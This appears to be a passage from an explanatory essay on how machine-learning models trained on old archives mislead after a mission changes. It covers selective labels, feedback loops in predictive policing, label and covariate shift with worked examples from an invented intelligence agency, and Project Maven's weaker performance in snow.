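In the invented agency, this would happen if the filing system marked every report as irrelevant until an analyst changed the entry. Then 191 of the 200 espionage reports the agency collected would be labelled "irrelevant". A model that could recognise espionage perfectly from the wording would learn that such reports should get the espionage label 4.5 per cent of the time (9 out of 200). For terrorism, the figure would be 45 per cent (270 out of 600). If the agency left unopened reports out of the training data, the figures would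 rise to 45 and 90 per cent. Both would still be wrong, but the gap between the two subjects would shrink from tenfold to twofold.

Leaving out the unexamined cases does not always help much, as a study of heart patients found. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors confirm the diagnosis by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for patients they already suspect have the condition. In the emergency department data, 2,437 visits led to a catheter test within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither that test nor a stress test.

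The researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had the catheter test, to predict whether they then received a stent or bypass surgery. They measured ranking accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among tested patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

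Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to doctors' reasons for testing. Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets a catheter test only if the symptoms, a blood test or something else worries the doctor. So among tested patients, those with normal-looking ECGs are unusually likely to be ill. A model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign, and then does the same for people whose doctors saw no reason to worry.

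Part of the drop could have come from measuring a different outcome in the untested group, where nobody knew the state of the patients' arteries, but a second experiment makes this an unlikely explanation for the reversal. The researchers trained further models on a Chinese hospital's records, each with a different form of the disease as its label, and tried them on the same untested patients with the same 30-day outcome. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no mark on the ECG, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3 per cent had a major event, compared with 5.7 per cent of the tenth it rated most at risk.

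In simulations, the reversal occurred only when doctors tested selectively and a form of the disease was undetectable from the model's inputs. Reweighting the training cases by the model's inputs alone did not prevent the reversal, because those inputs did not include the doctors' reasons for testing.

The study doesn't directly address outdated priorities, because the hospital had not changed its mission. But it shows that a model can rank examined cases well and unexamined ones backwards, and that testing on labelled records alone would have revealed only the good result. An intelligence archive may present the same two conditions, if analysts examined only some reports and the files don't always record why. During the counterterrorism years, for example, an analyst may have opened a dull report about a trading company because of a tip that the file doesn't mention. It is not known whether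 a model trained on such files would also rank unexamined reports backwards.

### The loop in predictive policing

The filters described so far are human decisions made before the model existed. Once an institution uses a model to direct attention, the model becomes a filter too. Its scores guide where people look, and what they find there becomes training data for the next version, which creates a feedback loop.

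*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example. A decision-maker multiplies one input by a weight, accepts every case that scores zero or more, and sees outcomes only for accepted cases. With any positive weight, the decision-maker accepts only cases with an input of 1, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on these cases always favours a larger weight, up to the maximum allowed. Outcomes from the rejected cases might have supported a smaller weight, but they are never recorded.

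Researchers have studied the loop most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose places for extra patrols. Kristian Lum and William Isaac began this line of work with *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), a study of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey instead of police records. They combined the survey with a synthetic population matching the city's demographics and compared the resulting estimate with police records from 2010.

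Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. They write that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". In their test, the algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate according to the survey.

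That part of the study concerned the records the police already had. To examine the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest kept growing. Because the 20 per cent was assumed, this result shows how the algorithm would respond to the extra crimes but not how many more crimes real patrols find.

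*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in one neighbourhood and black balls for those in another. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The urn represents both the archive and the predictive model, because the mix of recorded crimes sets the odds of where the police go next.

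If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a random value that depends only on the numbers of balls at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are the same. If the rates differ at all, the police eventually send every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime. With rates of 11 and 10 per cent, for example, the first neighbourhood would eventually get all the patrols, though a fair division would be nearly equal.

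Ensign and colleagues also simulated pairs of Oakland districts, using the drug data from Lum and Isaac. The district with the most records started with 609 balls and the second with 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share drifted to 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days. The same thing happened when they paired the first district with one that had only seven past incidents. The first district had 87 times as many records as that one, but its estimated rate of drug use was only about one and a half times as high.

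Residents also report crimes, regardless of where police patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports the same weight as crimes found by police, the error shrank but did not disappear. They also proposed discarding some police finds from heavily patrolled areas, which removed the drift in their simulations. Their model makes one assumption that favors the police, which is that officers and residents both record crime at its true rate. It is also very simple, with two places and no information except counts.

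### Replies and later evidence

In the main reply, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) objected that most such systems learn from crimes the public reports, like burglary and car theft, and rarely from arrests, so any loop would lead towards places where residents call for help. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, but the paper also had evidence from a randomised trial, which the earlier studies lacked.

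In three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map with 20 small boxes to patrol. An algorithm drew the boxes on some days and a human analyst drew them on others, and the officers didn't know which. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Compared with the analyst's days, arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

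The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not skew arrests more than an analyst's choices did. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the police switched between algorithm and analyst from day to day. The trial therefore could not show what happens when one system uses data from its own results for years. If the analysts relied on the same old records, both methods could also share the same error.

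Lum answered the objection about reported crime in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG. She explained that the Oakland data already included drug incidents without an arrest. She also argued that reports have gaps, since some communities call the police less often than others. The loop would make even perfectly representative records unrepresentative once extra patrols began to produce extra finds. But The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study did not use predictions that any police force had actually received, a limitation her answers could not remove.

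Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, obtained PredPol's predictions from a US jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the list of crimes the software used to choose patrol boxes. PredPol kept computing boxes from the old list but didn't send them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols.

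The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. They also appeared to increase recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. The effect on later rankings therefore depends on the offence. If patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries enter the record and the place should slowly lose its high ranking. If patrols mainly uncover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, the ranking reinforces itself.

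Reading intelligence reports probably resembles the traffic case more than the burglary case, because opening a report about a spy labels the report without deterring the spy. Intelligence agencies also receive warnings from allied services, which, like residents' calls, arrive whatever the model's ranking. By analogy with the urn, these should weaken the loop without removing it. These are all inferences from policing, as no public study has measured such a loop inside an intelligence agency.

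A model might produce an imbalance even without biased records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found in 2022 that predictive policing algorithms created feedback loops from completely random crime data, and attributed them to the choice of model. Semsar and colleagues doubt that the model was to blame. The simulated police could visit only ten places a day, so some places had to receive more attention than others, and no hotspots formed when the researchers switched the feedback off. Under either explanation, cleaning the old records would not prevent a new imbalance if an institution keeps retraining its model on whatever that model leads people to find.

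Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation on real crime records from Baltimore, over 300 days and in eight settings. They compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, an older approach that maps where recent crimes were densest. One version of the map used a month of records and another used a year. PredPol's method had the best average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and was also the fairest on most measures. But its patrols became less evenly distributed among neighbourhoods in all eight settings, while patrols based on the one-year map did so in three. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings.

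With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's method moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, as earlier studies would suggest, but with records of all crimes it moved them towards white ones in most settings. The drift also sometimes paused or reversed when the pattern of reported crime changed. The urn's steady rise to 100 per cent is therefore too simple as a forecast for a real city, and is more useful as a warning about what happens when nothing from outside interrupts the loop.

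Many early predictive policing programmes have ended or changed, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), although prediction is now common in everyday police software. At the workshop it records, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued that critics should compare algorithms with what police did before, when a sergeant sent extra officers to places he thought were crime-prone. The Baltimore simulation partly supports his argument, since the older method also had feedback problems. An agency whose analysts keep reading about familiar targets has a feedback loop too, with or without AI.

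### From 90 old finds and 10 new ones

The expected-path calculation below estimates how long an old mission can keep its lead when the new one is more rewarding. It uses average growth and leaves out luck. All the numbers are invented.

The agency's archive has 90 finds about terrorism, the old mission, and 10 about espionage, the new one. Analysts divide their hours between the two subjects in proportion to past finds. An hour spent on terrorism yields one find on average, and an hour spent on espionage yields two, so espionage is the better use of time.

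At first, nine of every ten hours go to terrorism and produce nine finds, which adds 10 per cent to the 90 terrorism finds already recorded. The remaining hour goes to espionage and produces two finds, which adds 20 per cent to the 10 already recorded. Espionage finds always grow at twice the percentage rate of terrorism finds, so they increase as the square of terrorism finds. If O is the total number of terrorism finds (the old mission) and N is the total number of espionage finds (the new mission), then N = O²/810.

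| Terrorism finds | Espionage finds | Espionage share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 270 | 90 | 25% |
| 540 | 360 | 40% |
| 810 | 810 | 50% |

The analysts need 1,120 hours to reach an equal number of finds on the two subjects. By then the archive holds 810 finds on each and is about sixteen times its original size. If the analysts had split their hours evenly from the start, they would have reached equal numbers in 160 hours.

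The delay depends heavily on how much more productive the new problem is. If an hour on espionage yielded three finds, the two subjects would draw level at 270 finds each, but if it yielded one and a half, they would need 7,290 each. With an advantage of only 10 per cent, as in the urn example with crime rates of 11 and 10 per cent, they would need about 314 billion each. The proof that the better option eventually wins is correct, but no institution would last long enough for that to happen with so small an advantage. If the two subjects were equally productive, the split would on average stay at 90 to 10 indefinitely.

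An agency that divides its hours in proportion to past finds keeps looking at both subjects. A reading queue can skew the records more, because analysts may never reach the lower items. If all the attention goes to whichever problem has the most past finds, the same 1,120 hours leave the archive with 1,210 finds about terrorism and 10 about espionage. Espionage never catches up, however productive that work would have been. The agency will not discover its mistake from its own finds unless it sets aside some time to read reports at random.

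## Old base rates in new decisions

An archive can go out of date even if it was carefully collected and labelled. If the invented agency had read and correctly labelled every report within its reach, its model would still have learned how common each kind of report was in those years. When that mix changes, the model's probabilities become wrong, and anyone who knows the new mix can calculate by how much. The order of the reading queue may also become wrong, depending on how many kinds of relevant report share the queue.

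### Replacing an old base rate

A classifier's score for a class is a posterior probability, which is the chance that an item belongs to the class once the model has taken its contents into account. Bayes' theorem connects this to the base rate:

P(class | report) = P(report | class) × P(class) ÷ P(report)

The vertical bar means "given". P(class) is the base rate. P(report | class), the likelihood, is how often that class produces a report like this one. P(report) is the same for every class, so it only rescales the results to add up to one.

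Under label shift the base rates change and the likelihoods stay the same. Dividing the old posterior by the old base rate therefore leaves something proportional to the likelihood, and multiplying that by the new base rate gives the new posterior:

new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new base rate ÷ old base rate)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) derives the rule in this way and gives the example of an outbreak. When one of several diseases with the same symptoms spreads, a classifier trained earlier should shift its diagnoses towards that disease, even though the symptoms haven't changed.

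The ratio in brackets is the importance weight of the class. Engineers can multiply a finished model's probabilities by it, as here, or multiply training examples by it and retrain the model. The first method doesn't require the archive, but it requires a model that was well calibrated for the old mix, and someone has to know or estimate the new base rates.

The "old base rate" in the formula is the one the model learned, which may never have matched the real rate. If the selection of items for collection, examination and labelling had depended only on their class, dividing by the archive's proportions would correct for that selection as well as for the old mix of classes.

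### One relevant class

It would be natural to expect outdated base rates to spoil a ranking. With only two classes, relevant and irrelevant, they can't.

The proof is short if one uses odds, the probability that a report is relevant divided by the probability that it is irrelevant. Applying the formula to both classes and dividing one result by the other gives:

new odds = old odds × c, where c = (new base rate of relevant ÷ old base rate of relevant) ÷ (new base rate of irrelevant ÷ old base rate of irrelevant)

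The number c depends only on the base rates, so it is the same for every report. Multiplying all the odds by the same positive number cannot change their order, and a report with higher odds always has a higher probability, so the old ranking is still correct.

The probabilities themselves can be far off. Suppose that relevant reports rise from 1 to 5 per cent of the total, which makes c about 5.2. A report that the old model scores at 0.20 now has a 0.57 chance of being relevant, and one scored at 0.50 has a 0.84 chance. Analysts who read from the top of the queue until the end of the day would see the reports in the same order, but those who open only reports scored above 0.50 would leave many unread that are more likely relevant than not.

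*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that a single classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two collections of items with different base rates.

A cut-off with a statistical guarantee can still fail badly if successes were more common in the past data than in the new cases. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, studied methods that chemists can use to decide which compounds to test in the laboratory. One method uses labelled past compounds to set a cut-off so that, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the selected compounds are duds. If duds made up 20 per cent of the past compounds but 80 per cent of the new ones, the true figure can approach 40 per cent in the worst case. The guarantee holds when duds were at least as common among the past compounds as among the new ones.

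### Stable rankings in hospitals

Hospitals have measured something close to the two-class case, because they run risk models for years and learn what happened to the patients. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to estimate the risk that each of more than five million veterans will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared its scores with later outcomes. Between the first and last years of the study, the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent.

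The model's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used in the heart study, stayed stable. The proof predicts this, since AUC doesn't depend on how many patients had the outcome. In both the first and last years, the tenth of veterans with the highest scores had about 48 per cent of all the bad outcomes. But the share of that group who had a bad outcome fell from 18.3 per cent to 14.3 per cent, a drop of about a fifth, and the overall rate fell by about the same proportion. Calibration also worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

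The pandemic changed how veterans used health care, and 19 of the model's inputs shifted noticeably, so this was not pure label shift. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they associated with the drift, the drift did not shrink. The lower rate of bad outcomes is therefore a more likely explanation for most of the lost precision.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case. Researchers trained several models on 2003 records to predict kidney injury in hospital patients. Between 2003 and 2012, the rate of these injuries fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUCs stayed around 0.75.

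The harm from outdated probabilities depends on the decisions people base on them. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports, based on 30 medical classification tasks, that ignoring changed base rates could have severe consequences for calibration, cut-offs and performance estimates. But Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found milder effects in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which followed models for three conditions at two German hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the net benefit of acting on the alerts, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not measurably change at the relevant thresholds.

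### Two relevant classes in one queue

The invented agency has two relevant classes, terrorism and espionage, so the proof no longer applies to its ranking. In its counterterrorism years, 90 per cent of reports were irrelevant, 9 per cent concerned terrorism and 1 per cent concerned espionage. Now 90 per cent are still irrelevant, but 3 per cent concern terrorism and 7 per cent concern espionage.

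Two reports arrive. Report A describes chemicals in a rented garage and is ten times as typical of terrorism as of either other class, so its likelihoods for irrelevant, terrorism and espionage are in the proportion 1, 10, 1. Report B describes a foreign diplomat's private meetings with an engineer and is ten times as typical of espionage, so its likelihoods are 1, 1, 10. Multiplying base rates by likelihoods gives the following:

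| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Old base rates × likelihoods | 0.90, 0.90, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.10 |
| Chance of relevance, old mix | 0.91 ÷ 1.81 = 0.50 | 0.19 ÷ 1.09 = 0.17 |
| New base rates × likelihoods | 0.90, 0.30, 0.07 | 0.90, 0.03, 0.70 |
| Chance of relevance, new mix | 0.37 ÷ 1.27 = 0.29 | 0.73 ÷ 1.63 = 0.45 |

The old model ranks A well above B, but the correct order is now the reverse. The only error is in the base rates, since the model accurately represents what terrorism and espionage reports look like and the agency cares equally about finding either.

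The cause is the weight that base rates give to each kind of evidence. Under the old mix, evidence of terrorism counted nine times as much towards relevance as equally strong evidence of espionage, because terrorism was nine times as common. Under the new mix, evidence of espionage counts 2.3 times as much as equally strong evidence of terrorism. To tie with report A, report B would have had to be 82 times as typical of espionage as of irrelevant material under the old base rates, but only about five times as typical under the new ones.

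Dividing each new base rate by the old one gives weights of 1 for irrelevant, 1/3 for terrorism and 7 for espionage. The old model gave report A probabilities of 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006. Weighting changes these to 0.497, 0.166 and 0.039, and the two relevant classes make up 0.29 of their total. Report B's probabilities of 0.826, 0.083 and 0.092 become 0.826, 0.028 and 0.642, and the relevant classes make up 0.45 of the total. Both shares match the bottom row of the table, and report B again correctly ranks above report A.

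The same weights affect which team should read a report. The espionage weight is 21 times the terrorism weight, so even a report that the old model rated 20 times as likely to concern terrorism as espionage should now go to the espionage analysts.

Some pairs of reports keep their order when the mix changes. If one report is stronger evidence than another of both terrorism and espionage, relative to irrelevant material, it ranks higher whatever the base rates. The order also stays the same if terrorism and espionage become more common by the same factor, since this again multiplies all the odds of relevance by a single number. Two reports can switch places only if the ratio of terrorism to espionage changes and one report is stronger evidence of terrorism while the other is stronger evidence of espionage.

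### When the model gives only one score

The repair requires a separate probability for each class. Many triage models give only the probability that an item is relevant, because their developers trained them only on the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant". Such a model would score A at 0.50 and B at 0.17, but an engineer could not tell how much of either score came from terrorism.

The two-class correction would not help. Relevant reports make up 10 per cent of the total both before and after the change, so both weights equal 1 and the scores do not change. A manager who monitored only the share of relevant reports would also see nothing unusual.

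This does not contradict the proof, which assumes that relevant reports as a group look the same as before. Terrorism reports have fallen from 90 to 30 per cent of that group, so a typical relevant report looks different even though a typical terrorism report does not. Choi makes a related point about chemists, who may use a continuous measurement to divide compounds into "target" and "non-target". If some values become more or less common, a typical non-target can look different even if the compounds at each value stay the same.

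If espionage reports have their own queue, they no longer compete with terrorism reports, but they can still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one report has likelihoods of 1, 10, 3 and another has 1, 1, 2. The old model gives them espionage scores of 0.016 and 0.020, so it ranks the second report higher. With the new base rates, the correct scores are 0.149 and 0.131, so the first report should rank higher. The old model scored it low because it could easily have been about terrorism, which is now a less likely explanation.

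The same complication affects performance measures. With two classes, neither recall (the share of relevant items a model catches) nor specificity (the share of irrelevant items it correctly leaves out) depends on base rates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that with three classes, a shift in frequency between two of them can change the measured specificity for the third even if the classifier stays the same. An agency's measured specificity for espionage reports could therefore rise or fall only because the mix of other reports had changed.

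### Measured effects with many classes

Image classifiers provide some of the clearest measurements of label shift, because researchers can create it by choosing how many pictures of each class to include. Sipka and colleagues trained a classifier on Places365, a collection of photographs of different kinds of places, with all the classes about equally common. On a test set in which a few classes were common and most were rare, it identified 58.2 per cent of the pictures correctly. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio of new to old base rates raised this to 88.1 per cent without retraining.

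An agency with a lopsided archive has the opposite problem, and correcting the base rates helped less in that case. A classifier trained on the uneven mix and tested on an even one improved from 25.1 to 33.0 per cent accuracy. The correction cannot replace the pictures of rare classes that were missing from training. The gain also depended on how the researchers estimated the old base rates. Counting the training labels in each class raised accuracy to only 28.0 per cent, while averaging the model's predictions on its training pictures raised it to 33.0. This suggests that the model had learned a somewhat different mix from the one in the labels.

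In these tests the researchers knew the new base rates exactly, and the pictures within each class came from the same source as before. A test on plant photographs was more realistic. The classifier had to choose among 10,000 species, and Sipka and colleagues had to estimate the new base rates from 2,072 unlabelled pictures. Accuracy rose from 37.95 to 41.35 per cent, a useful gain but much smaller than the 30 points gained on Places365.

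All these figures measure whether the model picks the right class for each picture, not whether it puts a queue in the right order. An experiment in Goto (2026), *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, is closer to ordering a queue. It used Santander bank records to rank 24 financial products by how likely each customer was to add them in the next month. Developers often give rare products extra weight when training such models, which affects the scores in much the same way as teaching the model false base rates.

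Goto first took a model trained without weights and shifted its scores by exactly the amount the weights implied. The quality of its top-seven lists fell by about 0.16 from 0.808, where 1 is perfect. This fits the theory that wrong base rates can damage a ranking when they are wrong by different factors for different classes. A model trained with the weights did much worse, scoring 0.117, because the extreme weights also distorted its scores in ways the formula does not describe. These lists ranked products for one customer, whereas a triage queue ranks many items against each other, so the results do not show how large the loss would be at an intelligence agency.

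### When items within a class change

The correction relies on the strong assumption that items within each class look the same as before. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (Tasche, 2024) formally defines this to mean that every possible set of inputs has the same probability within each class in the old and new data.

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it is reasonable to assume that what each class looks like stays the same when the class causes the evidence, as diseases cause symptoms. Espionage also causes the traces it leaves in reports, but spies can change their methods when they think someone is watching. Fraud poses the same problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) lists changing fraud patterns as one reason class frequencies change, but new patterns would also change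 what fraud looks like, and the paper's method assumes that this stays the same.

Sometimes a model's scores show that a change in the base rate cannot be the whole explanation. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Deaths fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent of operations, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent. If only the base rate had changed, the average prediction would have fallen too, because patients who die tend to have higher scores and there would have been fewer of them. But patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, and surgeons may have been willing to operate on riskier cases because care had improved. EuroSCORE still ranked patients well by risk, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.85, so a model's ranking can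 remain accurate even when more than the base rate has changed.

Base rates may also change more in some groups than in others. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common in some age groups than in others, while its symptoms at any given age stay the same. Similarly, espionage might increase sharply in reports about chip makers and hardly at all in reports about shipping. A single weight of 7 would then be too low for the chip maker reports and too high for the shipping reports.

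If the archive has no label for a class, the formula fails because it divides by the old base rate, which is zero. Mismatched labels can be hard to spot from the data alone. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined tumour classes that one patient dataset included and another had no label for. The methods tested for estimating base rates did not reveal the gap, so someone had to find it in the documentation.

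The invented agency's model would fail most seriously against a new adversary. Suppose the foreign service behind the old espionage reports has become inactive, and another service with different methods now accounts for all the espionage. Report B fits the old service's methods but is no more typical of the new service than an irrelevant report is. Report C fits the new service's methods, so its true likelihoods are 1, 1, 10, but nothing in the archive resembles it, so the model treats its likelihoods as 1, 1, 1.

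With the correct new base rates and weights, the model gives B a 0.45 chance of relevance and C a 0.10 chance. The true figures are the reverse. Without the weights, the old model would have scored B at 0.17 and C at 0.10, which is also the wrong order but by a much smaller margin. The correction made the error worse because it multiplied the weight of the model's outdated representation of espionage by seven.

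## New inputs that the archive barely covers

Report C ranked low because nothing in the archive resembled it. New missions often bring unfamiliar material, such as documents in a language the institution seldom dealt with, data from a new kind of sensor, or reports from a part of the world it had not watched closely. The correct answer for each item may be as clear as ever, but the model was trained on few or no examples like it.

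If that is all that has changed, the situation is one of covariate shift. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer, such as "tank" or "no tank". Covariate shift then means:

p_new(x) ≠ p_old(x), but p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x)

A picture of a tank in snow shows a tank whether the army using the model is in Iraq or Ukraine, but such pictures are rare in Iraq. The base-rate correction does not fit this case because it assumes that tanks as a group look the same as before.

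### Weighting the old images

Under covariate shift, the importance weight depends on the input instead of the class:

w(x) = p_new(x) ÷ p_old(x)

Let error(x) be a model's average error on input x. The shift doesn't change error(x), because it changes neither the model nor the link from x to y. The model's overall error in the new situation is the sum of p_new(x) × error(x) over all inputs. Since p_new(x) equals p_old(x) × w(x), this equals the sum of p_old(x) × w(x) × error(x). An engineer can estimate the second sum from the archive by multiplying the error on each old example by its weight and averaging the results. Training the model to minimize that average prepares it for the new situation using only old examples.

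Suppose 1 per cent of an archive's images show snow, but 70 per cent of images from the new place do. Each snow image in the archive gets a weight of 70 (0.70 ÷ 0.01), and each of the others gets about 0.30 (0.30 ÷ 0.99).

Whether the weights improve the model depends on what the model can learn. Suppose a pale, boxy shape is equally common in desert and snow. In the desert it is usually a building and has a 10 per cent chance of being a truck, but in snow that chance is 80 per cent. A flexible model that takes the background into account can learn both figures from any mix of images if it has enough examples, because the right answer for a snowy picture does not depend on how many desert pictures there are. Such a model therefore needs no weighting. Statisticians call a model well specified if it can represent the true relationship between input and answer.

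A more limited model might use only the shape, so it would have to give the same probability for both backgrounds. Without weights it would learn 0.11, which is almost the desert figure. With weights it would learn 0.59 (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80). That is wrong for both backgrounds, but its errors are smaller on average than those of the unweighted estimate where most pictures show snow.

Large neural networks are closer to the flexible model. If a network already classifies every training image correctly, the weights have little error left to multiply, so they may hardly change what it learns. But because the network is flexible, it has to learn about trucks in snow largely from pictures of trucks in snow.

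### What 10,000 images are worth

A few heavily weighted examples can dominate a weighted average, which makes it less reliable than the number of examples suggests. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

If the errors on different examples are independent and have equal variance, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average over the number of examples the formula gives. When all the weights are equal, that number is the actual number of examples.

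For an archive of 10,000 images with 1 per cent snow, used where 70 per cent of images show snow, the calculation is as follows:

| | Images | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 70 | 7,000 | 490,000 |
| No snow | 9,900 | 0.303 | 3,000 | 909 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 10,000 | 490,909 |

Dividing 10,000² by 490,909 gives about 204, so the archive is worth about 204 images from the new place. Adding a million more desert images would raise this figure by less than half an image, because the 100 snow images limit it. Adding 900 snow images instead would raise it to about 2,000. An archive's total size is therefore a poor guide to its value for a new mission.

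Even 204 may be too high, because drone video contains many nearly identical frames. If all 100 snow images came from one flight, they might show the same three trucks.

If the archive has no snow images, weighting cannot help, because there are none to multiply. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because every image in the archive would have the same weight of 0.30 and the formula would give the full 10,000. The only sign would be the average weight, which would be 0.30 instead of 1 because the archive covers only 30 per cent of the new inputs. Software that rescales the weights to an average of 1 would remove that sign. The model would still produce an answer for every snowy picture, but it would be extrapolating from pictures without snow.

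### Project Maven's desert video

The best-known case of missing coverage is Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video project. Its founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), begins with the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but the project's first task was to process drone video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign". In a Department of Defense article that year, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the project, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State.

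Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, explained in an interview with The Wire China why the project began with drone video from the Middle East. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who signed the memo establishing Maven, was worried about China. But American drones were flying over the Middle East, so the data came from there, and the AI might also save lives soonest there. The founders had to train their models on video from the current mission even though they anticipated the next one.

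According to Manson, the Maven team had access to several years of stored footage but could not make it work with current systems. It had to persuade other units to let it collect new video, then find people to label it. Military volunteers labeled it inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven's early models therefore learned mostly from recent data rather than old files, but that data came only from places where the military was already fighting.

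Accounts of Project Maven's first results differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in December 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

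Both figures could be right if they measure different things. Software that finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also flags 120 rocks and clouds has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but only 40 per cent of its detections are correct. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, mentions false detections like these, including clouds labelled as flying school buses in Somalia and rocks labelled as buildings in Afghanistan. The models made these mistakes in the sort of place they were meant for, so unfamiliar terrain cannot explain all of Maven's later failures.

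### The figures from 2024

In 2024 several outlets repeated a comparison between Maven and soldiers, which York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, credits to Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven fell to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting, gives the 84 and 60 per cent figures for "objects" instead of tanks. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. Both accounts rely on the same reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

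*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides some independent support. It covers the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that adapted Maven for choosing targets and whose analysts Bloomberg had compared with the software. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the corps's development exercises. Soldiers told them that an algorithm had got worse as the weather shifted, and that they had worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed them losing accuracy. The study deliberately leaves out details of a system still in use and gives no percentages for the weather problem.

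The fall from 60 to 30 per cent is hard to interpret because York does not give a figure for soldiers looking at the same snowy images. Snow can cover a vehicle and blur its outline, so people may do worse too. The drop probably comes partly from a lack of snowy training images and partly from snowy images being harder, but the published numbers do not show how much each contributes.

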